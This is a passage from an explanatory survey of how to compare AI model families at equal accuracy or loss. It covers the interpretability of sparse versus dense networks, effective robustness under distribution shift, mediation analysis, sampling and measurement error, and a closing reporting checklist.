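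The 80% score also overstates how well people understood the units. The two pictures in each question were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme pictures for two of the networks, scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they were close to chance. Networks that score equally on the easy test could therefore differ on a harder one.

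### Sparse activations at equal loss

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared small language models trained on children's stories. In their sparse models, only the K most active neurons in each feedforward layer (the layers between the attention layers) keep their values, and the rest become zero. They trained 35 models with different values of K and different widths M, where M = 1 means 256 neurons per layer. The loss was approximately

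L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

A wider model can therefore make up for having fewer active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide (8^(0.015/0.038)) to keep the loss constant.

To measure interpretability, they gave GPT-4o-mini the passages that most activated a neuron and asked it to describe them. The model then used only this description to predict whether the neuron was active in 20 other passages, ten of which activated it. The table shows its average accuracy over 100 neurons from each model:

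| Model | Neurons per layer | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Neither a higher loss nor a greater width can explain the sparse model's lead. Among the dense models, the wider ones had lower loss and higher scores, although the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap. A weaker model is therefore not always easier to explain, so researchers cannot assume which way unequal performance will bias a comparison.

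The test may still favour sparse activations. A neuron in the sparse model is active on about one token in 1,000 on average, so the passages that activate it may be more alike and easier to describe. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how rarely a vision unit was active and how well people predicted its activity. The score is also an average per neuron, so it does not account for the sparse model having eight times as many neurons to explain in each layer as the dense model with the same loss.

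### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

The layers of a transformer pass information along in numbers called residual channels. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron can read from and write to every channel. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept shrank gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

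The researchers, at OpenAI, trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

1. They gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel.
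2. They replaced the activation of each switched-off node with its average over the training data.
3. They adjusted the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes, and took the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15.
4. They counted the edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

A loss of 0.15 means that the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of e^(−0.15), or about 86%. Fixing the loss prevents a circuit from looking small because it does the task badly. When the sparse and dense models had similar pretraining losses, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks.

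The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. Removing circuits like this from the full model made it perform much worse on the tasks.

Gao and colleagues also offer some evidence that their sparse and dense models behave alike. Both kinds had difficulty predicting mostly the same tokens, with a correlation comparable to that between dense models trained with different random seeds. One sparse circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list dilutes the signal and the model closes the list wrongly. Dense models of similar capability also failed on these lists. This suggests that the models use similar methods, though different methods could fail on the same lists.

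### The frontier of capability and interpretability

Comparing two models with the same loss shows how they differ only at that level of performance. Gao and colleagues therefore trained models of many sizes and degrees of sparsity, then plotted circuit size against pretraining loss. The capability-interpretability frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures. A researcher can compare the frontiers of two families at every loss they share, much as a baseline curve allows comparisons of robustness at every in-distribution accuracy.

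With the total number of weights fixed, making the weights sparser shrinks a model's circuits but raises its loss. Widening the models improves this trade-off. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, wider models had both lower loss and smaller circuits.

Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, and it did not improve the frontier between the two. An undertrained model can therefore look more interpretable than a fully trained one with the same architecture, which is why models need to be compared at equal loss.

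The frontier doesn't account for computation. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore train a far more capable dense model than a weight-sparse one. SoLU, by contrast, slowed training by less than 1%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers still struggle to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

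### Counting edges or nodes

Counting edges favours models with sparse weights. A dense model has 100 edges between ten neurons and ten channels. If only one weight in 100 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are in random positions, the same nodes have about one edge. A forum post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* acknowledges that sparse weights "naturally" imply sparse circuits when researchers treat neurons and channels as the features.

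*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a trained vision transformer. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang then found the circuit that determines whether a model assigns a picture to that class, and compared circuits that matched their own models' classifications equally well.

The circuits had about 3 times fewer weights after 70% pruning and 9 times fewer after 90%, but removing the same shares of weights at random would give almost the same reductions. The circuits did not use fewer nodes after pruning. They used 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the main pruned models. Even the models with 90% of their weights removed, which had lost about 20 points of accuracy, did not have circuits with fewer nodes.

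Developers normally fine-tune pruned models to recover accuracy, so Zhang also fine-tuned an unpruned model. One test measured how well a neuron's activation separates one class from the others, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. The original model scored 0.853, the unpruned model scored 0.773 after fine-tuning, and the model with 70% pruning and fine-tuning scored 0.791. The drop therefore came from fine-tuning, and pruning recovered part of it.

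These results don't refute Gao and colleagues, whose models were sparse for much of their training and could adapt to having few connections. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. At equal task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges. However, the full models may still have different pretraining losses when their task losses are equal.

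### Circuits that the model does not use

A search for small circuits can also find ones that play no part in the full model's behaviour. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" if a sentence's opening clause named a man and "when" if it named a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of cases right. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

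In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The search often found such a circuit, which failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those same-gender sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

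Layer normalisation contributes to the problem. Switching off most nodes weakens the remaining signal, and the normalisation then amplifies it, so a few nodes can produce an effect that took many nodes in the full model. When Drori stopped this extra amplification, the circuits became much larger. Zhang found that the amplification can also bias comparisons between models. Without a limit on it, circuits from the original model and the 70%-pruned models lost far more fidelity than those from the 90%-pruned models, which made heavily pruned models look simpler.

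Drori's results reveal a flaw in the circuit search, but they do not show that sparse training fails. Drori suggests comparing sparse and dense models again, using a search that finds more faithful circuits.

### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights rather than searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to identify such places. They then tested the program on new text. If the program is right, restoring the weight only at the places it identifies should undo most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should undo little.

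In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15.0% of nonzero weights had a reliable explanation, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model trained on a different kind of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim made a closer comparison between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. The share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The two models were not matched by loss, so the sparse model may be easier to explain partly because it is less capable.

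Single weights also tend to have smaller effects in dense models, which makes those effects harder to explain. But the effects of weights in sparse models were still easier to explain when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size.

The percentages cover only nonzero weights, and the dense model has many more of these. For every 100,000 weights, the sparse model has about 2,000 nonzero ones, of which roughly 190 have an explanation and about 1,800 do not. The dense model has about 1,500 explained weights and 98,500 unexplained ones.

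## What it means to hold accuracy fixed

These comparisons all hold some measure of performance fixed, such as ImageNet accuracy, a capability score or pretraining loss. Whether that makes a comparison fairer depends on why the models differed on that measure.

### Confounder or mediator

Suppose well-funded laboratories prefer transformers and train their models for longer. Longer training raises both ID and OOD accuracy, so the transformers will do better under a shift even if their architecture contributes nothing. Funding is then a confounder because it affects both the choice of architecture and OOD accuracy. Laboratories rarely publish how much they spend on a model, but ID accuracy reflects much of that spending, so comparing models at equal ID accuracy removes much of the bias.

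For language models, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly treats the number of parameters as a common upstream cause of a model's capabilities, though it warns that its statistical model does not allow causal inference.

Suppose the transformer's design makes training more effective. The architecture then raises in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and what the model learns also raises out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In this case ID accuracy is a mediator, a step on the path from architecture to OOD accuracy. Comparing models at equal ID accuracy leaves out a real benefit of the architecture.

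VanderWeele (2015), in *Mediation Analysis*, a guide for health researchers, explains how to separate the two parts with a pair of regressions. Applied to two model families, they are

OOD = φ₀ + φ₁ · F

OOD = θ₀ + θ₁ · F + θ₂ · ID

Here F is 1 for models of one family and 0 for models of the other. The coefficient φ₁ is the total effect of the family on OOD accuracy, and θ₁ is the direct effect, which remains at equal ID accuracy. The difference φ₁ − θ₁ is the indirect effect, which passes through ID accuracy. A difference in ρ between two families corresponds to the direct effect.

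In practice, the difference in ID accuracy between two families usually comes partly from budgets and training data and partly from the design. Controlling for ID accuracy removes both parts, and a regression on accuracies alone cannot separate them.

### A better model with no effective robustness

The ImageNetV2 baseline from Andreassen and colleagues shows how much the control can remove. Consider two imaginary models:

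| Model | ID accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 76% | 64.0% | 66.0% | +2.0 |
| D | 82% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 0 |

Model D has no effective robustness, but it is 6 points more accurate than C on ordinary pictures and 5.3 points more accurate on shifted ones. The 5.3 points are D's 7.3-point lead in expected accuracy minus C's 2-point lead in ρ. D is the better model to deploy unless it costs much more to run.

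Someone choosing between these two finished models needs only their OOD accuracies. A developer deciding which architecture to train needs the total effect, with each design trained as well as the budget allows. A researcher can use ρ to learn whether a design helps with the shift in a way that additional ordinary training would not. ρ also helps predict what will happen if someone later brings the other family up to the same ID accuracy.

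Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, recommend defining the effect of interest before choosing a regression. Their example is a college preparation programme that may work partly by making students more self-aware. To measure the rest of its effect, one would like to observe an otherwise identical programme that doesn't influence self-awareness, but none exists.

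Researchers can lower a network's ID accuracy to a chosen value, such as 76%, by stopping training early, removing training images, shrinking the network, or making it guess at random on some images. These methods do not all have the same effect on OOD accuracy. Random guessing, for example, can raise ρ. A claim about robustness at equal accuracy is therefore incomplete unless the researcher says how the accuracies were made equal.

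A review that averaged differences in raw OOD accuracy from some studies with differences in ρ from others would be treating two different quantities as one. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) objects to the same mistake in summaries of regressions with different control variables.

### What else has to be equal

Estimating a direct effect also requires accounting for anything else that influences both ID and OOD accuracy. Randomly assigning architectures would not be enough, because other choices would still affect ID accuracy and could also affect OOD accuracy.

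VanderWeele illustrates the danger with a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy. After three months, the patients assigned to therapy had fewer symptoms of depression but were taking more antidepressants. In a regression that controlled for antidepressants, the drugs appeared to make depression worse, and the therapy's direct effect appeared larger than its total effect. This was probably because patients in more difficult circumstances were more likely to take the drugs.

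Data augmentation can mislead a comparison of models in the same way. RandAug with MixUp slightly lowered ResNet-50's ID accuracy but improved its performance on corrupted images. If a family's models differ mainly in whether their training included such augmentation, those with higher ID accuracy will do worse under the shift, and a regression will make ID accuracy look harmful.

Developers often choose a recipe to suit the architecture, which complicates controlling for the recipe as well. The recipe is then partly an effect of the family, and it influences both accuracies. VanderWeele explains that in this situation analysts generally cannot separate direct and indirect effects without strong further assumptions, even if they have measured everything. They can still estimate a controlled direct effect, which is the difference between the families at one chosen ID accuracy, but this requires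 methods other than ordinary regression.

The accuracy at which two families are compared matters whenever their lines have different slopes. The two families in the earlier example have no single direct effect because their lines cross at 84% ID accuracy.

### Four designs

Researchers have held accuracy fixed in several ways, and each can fail:

| Design | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
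| Baseline curve | Ordinary models of every kind follow one curve | The family lies outside the accuracies that the curve covers |
| Matched pair | Each model is typical of its family | One is a weak member of its family and the other a strong one |
| Early stopping or less training data | Less training moves a model along its usual line | An undertrained model stands in for its family |
| Identical training recipe | The recipe suits both families equally | Somebody tuned the recipe for one of them |

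A baseline curve uses every available model, even if no two have the same accuracy. But its predictions become less certain as ID accuracy moves away from that of the models used to fit it. For example, if the baseline models centre on 70% ID accuracy and the slope on the logit scale is uncertain by 0.05, the prediction for a model near 70% hardly changes, but at 90% the expected OOD accuracy on ImageNetV2 changes by about one percentage point.

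A single curve may also fit every model poorly. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues pruned three kinds of CIFAR-10 network (removed many of their weights) and fitted a separate line to each architecture. Under a brightness shift, the average slope was between 0.90 and 1.00 for all three types of pruning. Under Gaussian noise, it was 0.55 for traditional pruning but −1.16 for a type in which the weights to keep are chosen before ordinary training. The fits under noise were poor, and one line through all these networks would describe none of them well.

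Taori and colleagues accept that a baseline may depend on architecture as well as ID accuracy. An analyst who fits a separate line to each family should compare those lines with each other, because measuring models against their own family's line would give every family an average ρ of about zero, however much the families differed.

Comparing two models with equal in-distribution accuracy doesn't require fitting a curve, and readers can check the two accuracies themselves. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are the best-known example. However, if one family is usually more accurate, a match will often pair one of its weaker models with one of the other family's stronger ones. A single pair also doesn't show how much robustness normally varies among models of equal accuracy, and this variation was very large on Camelyon17. Several pairs at different accuracies, each with repeated training runs, are much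 more convincing.

Stopping training early lets a researcher match accuracy exactly with almost no extra effort. It works for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, where Miller and colleagues found that training time did not change the line. It is risky for pre-trained networks, whose ρ rises and then falls during fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues found that ρ reached a higher peak in larger pre-trained networks. If a researcher stops a large network early to match a small one that has finished training, the large network may be near its peak while the small one has already lost its ρ. Changing the learning rate or the loss function did not remove this pattern.

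Matching accuracy by stopping training early can also mislead when labels are noisy, because the reversed trend that Sanyal and colleagues found appears only in fully fitted networks. Training on a random subset of the data avoids stopping early but still compares a deliberately weakened model with one that somebody might use.

Identical recipes hold the training fixed and let accuracy differ, so they estimate a total effect under that recipe. Even small choices in the recipe can greatly affect robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports average OOD robustness of 61% when training only the final layer and 73% when fine-tuning the whole model. A shared recipe that trains only the final layer favours the family whose existing features suit the task. The best remedy is to tune each family separately with the same budget and also report the results under the shared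 recipe.

### Sampling error

Every accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of test examples. If a model has accuracy p on n independent examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For accuracies typical of three image test sets, this gives:

| Test set | Accuracy | Pictures | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.9% | 50,000 | 0.19 |
| ImageNetV2 | 65% | 10,000 | 0.48 |
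| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 60% | 1,109 | 1.5 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so on the video frames it is almost 6 points wide. An error in ID accuracy also changes the expected OOD accuracy. The ImageNetV2 curve has a slope of about 1.2 in this range, so the standard error of one model's ρ is about √(0.48² + (1.2 × 0.19)²) ≈ 0.53 points. With that standard error, a ρ of 1 point for a single model is barely distinguishable from zero.

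Comparing two models on the same pictures is more precise, because pictures that both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose two models each score 65% on ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 pictures. If their mistakes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.67 points. If instead each model is the only one to be right on 8% of all the pictures, their results differ on 16% of them, and the standard error is √(0.16/10,000), or 0.40 points.

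Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much such pairing helps with language models. A language model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, this prediction noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many attempts as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

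An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so running it again on the same pictures adds no information. Retraining it with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on the training run, but even many seeds cannot show how much the result would change with other test pictures.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides clustered standard errors for examples that come in related groups, such as Camelyon17's patches. With 85,000 patches from ten slides and 80% accuracy, the formula for independent examples gives a standard error of 0.14 points. If outcomes on patches from the same slide have a correlation of only 0.01, the true standard error is about 1.3 points, roughly nine times as large.

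It also matters whether a claim is about one test set or a kind of distribution shift. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A claim that one family handles sketches better is about generalised accuracy, so its margin of error must account for which sketches were chosen.

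Safety scores often have another source of error, because a language model grades the answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) calculated standard errors that include variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. In two applications, the usual standard errors, which omit this variation, were 53–70% too small. Adding more questions does not remove this error.

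### Noise in the ID score

Errors in OOD accuracy scatter models above and below the line. Errors in ID accuracy do something worse, because they make the fitted line too flat. In ordinary linear regression,

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the models' true ID scores, and N is the variance of the errors. When a regression includes two families, V is the variance within each family.

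Suppose an analyst uses a 164-question benchmark to measure the capability of two families of language models. At 50% accuracy, the variance of a score is about 15 squared points. By Wang's rule of thumb, models answering the same questions share roughly half of that variance, which leaves N ≈ 7.6 squared points. If true scores within each family have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is V = 25, and the fitted slope is 77% of the true one.

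Now suppose one family is 10 points more capable on average, and each point of capability adds one point to a safety score in both families, so the more capable family scores 10 points higher on safety. The regression attributes 7.7 of those points to capability and the other 2.3 to family, although the families are equally safe at equal capability. VanderWeele gives the general result that, for a continuous mediator and outcome with no interaction, random error in the mediator makes the indirect effect look too small and biases the direct effect away from zero.

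Matching pairs of models by measured accuracy has the same problem. If two models have equal measured scores but one comes from a stronger family, that model's true score is probably higher, because it was probably a little unlucky on the test and the other a little lucky. The stronger family will therefore tend to look more robust than it is.

This bias is negligible for a baseline that covers AlexNet to EfficientNet on ImageNet, where the models' accuracies span more than 26 points and the standard error is about 0.2. It becomes serious when the benchmark is short or the models in a family have similar scores. Larger ID tests and repeated attempts reduce the bias, and an analyst who can estimate N can also correct for it statistically.

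A capability score can also be wrong in ways that more questions would not fix. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, and its results are sensitive to which benchmarks it includes and vary somewhat with which one serves as the fixed reference point. If one family's developers trained their models heavily for the chosen benchmarks, those models' capability scores will be too high, and they will look less safe than they should when compared with other families at equal capability.

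### Choice of scale and baseline

The choice of scale can change the sign of ρ, especially outside the range of the baseline models. Suppose one baseline model scores 60% on the ID test and 40% under the shift, and another scores 80% and 62%. A new model has 95% ID accuracy and 86.5% OOD accuracy. A line through the two baseline models gives:

| Scale | Expected OOD accuracy at 95% | ρ of the new model |
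|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 78.5% | +8.0 |
| Probit | 85.7% | +0.8 |
| Logit | 87.1% | −0.6 |

At 70% ID accuracy, halfway between the baseline models, the three predictions are all between 49.9% and 51.0%. The raw percentages are easy to reject, because extending their line to 100% ID accuracy gives an OOD accuracy of only 84%. But the probit and logit scales are both standard, and two points are too few to determine which is right. Even with many baseline models, the two scales may fit almost equally well within the range of the data and give different predictions outside it.

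In a logistic regression on individual answers, adding a control can also change a family's coefficient even if the control is not a confounder. Suppose half the pictures are easy and half are hard. One model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, and another has twice the odds of being right on each kind. Overall, they score 70.0% and 80.7%, so the second model's overall odds are only 1.79 times the first's. VanderWeele warns that subtracting the coefficient with the control from the one without it, as is done in linear regression, generally underestimates the indirect effect. Fitting a line to each model's overall accuracy avoids this particular problem.

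The choice of baseline models can also reverse a result. Suppose ordinary ImageNet models, web-trained models and a new model all have 76% ID accuracy. Under a shift, the ImageNet models score 64%, the web-trained models 68% and the new model 65%. Against the ImageNet models, the new model's ρ is +1. If the analyst fits the curve to equal numbers of ImageNet and web-trained models, the expected score is about 66% and ρ is −1. Both values are correct, but each is relative to a different group of models. Using two ID tests in the baseline changes the comparison again.

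Analysts can show how much such choices matter by refitting the curve under different ones. Taori and colleagues refitted their line 1,000 times with randomly resampled sets of models to get a range for it. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports refits for a related design, which holds accuracy at a target and compares how much training data each architecture needs to reach it. The paper compares networks that have a symmetry built in with ordinary ones, and fits a slope to show how the saving in data grows with the size of the symmetry group. The slope was 1.28 with all seven group sizes, 1.79 without the smallest groups, and 1.18 when the fit started one size later. Its exact value is uncertain, but it was positive in every fit.

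### A reporting checklist

A report that compares model families at equal accuracy should:

- State the decision or hypothesis that the comparison is meant to inform, and give the total difference in OOD accuracy as well as the difference in ρ.
- List every model's ID and OOD accuracy, training data and recipe, including how much tuning each family received.
- Explain how the accuracies became equal. If the researchers stopped training early or removed data, include the fully trained models too.
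- Name the ID test, the baseline models and the scale, and repeat the analysis with a reasonable alternative to each.
- Include the earlier checks on the fit, and make no claim outside the range of ID accuracy that both families cover.
- Give paired differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends, with clustering where examples are related.
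- Disclose the statistical model and its assumptions, as NIST advises.
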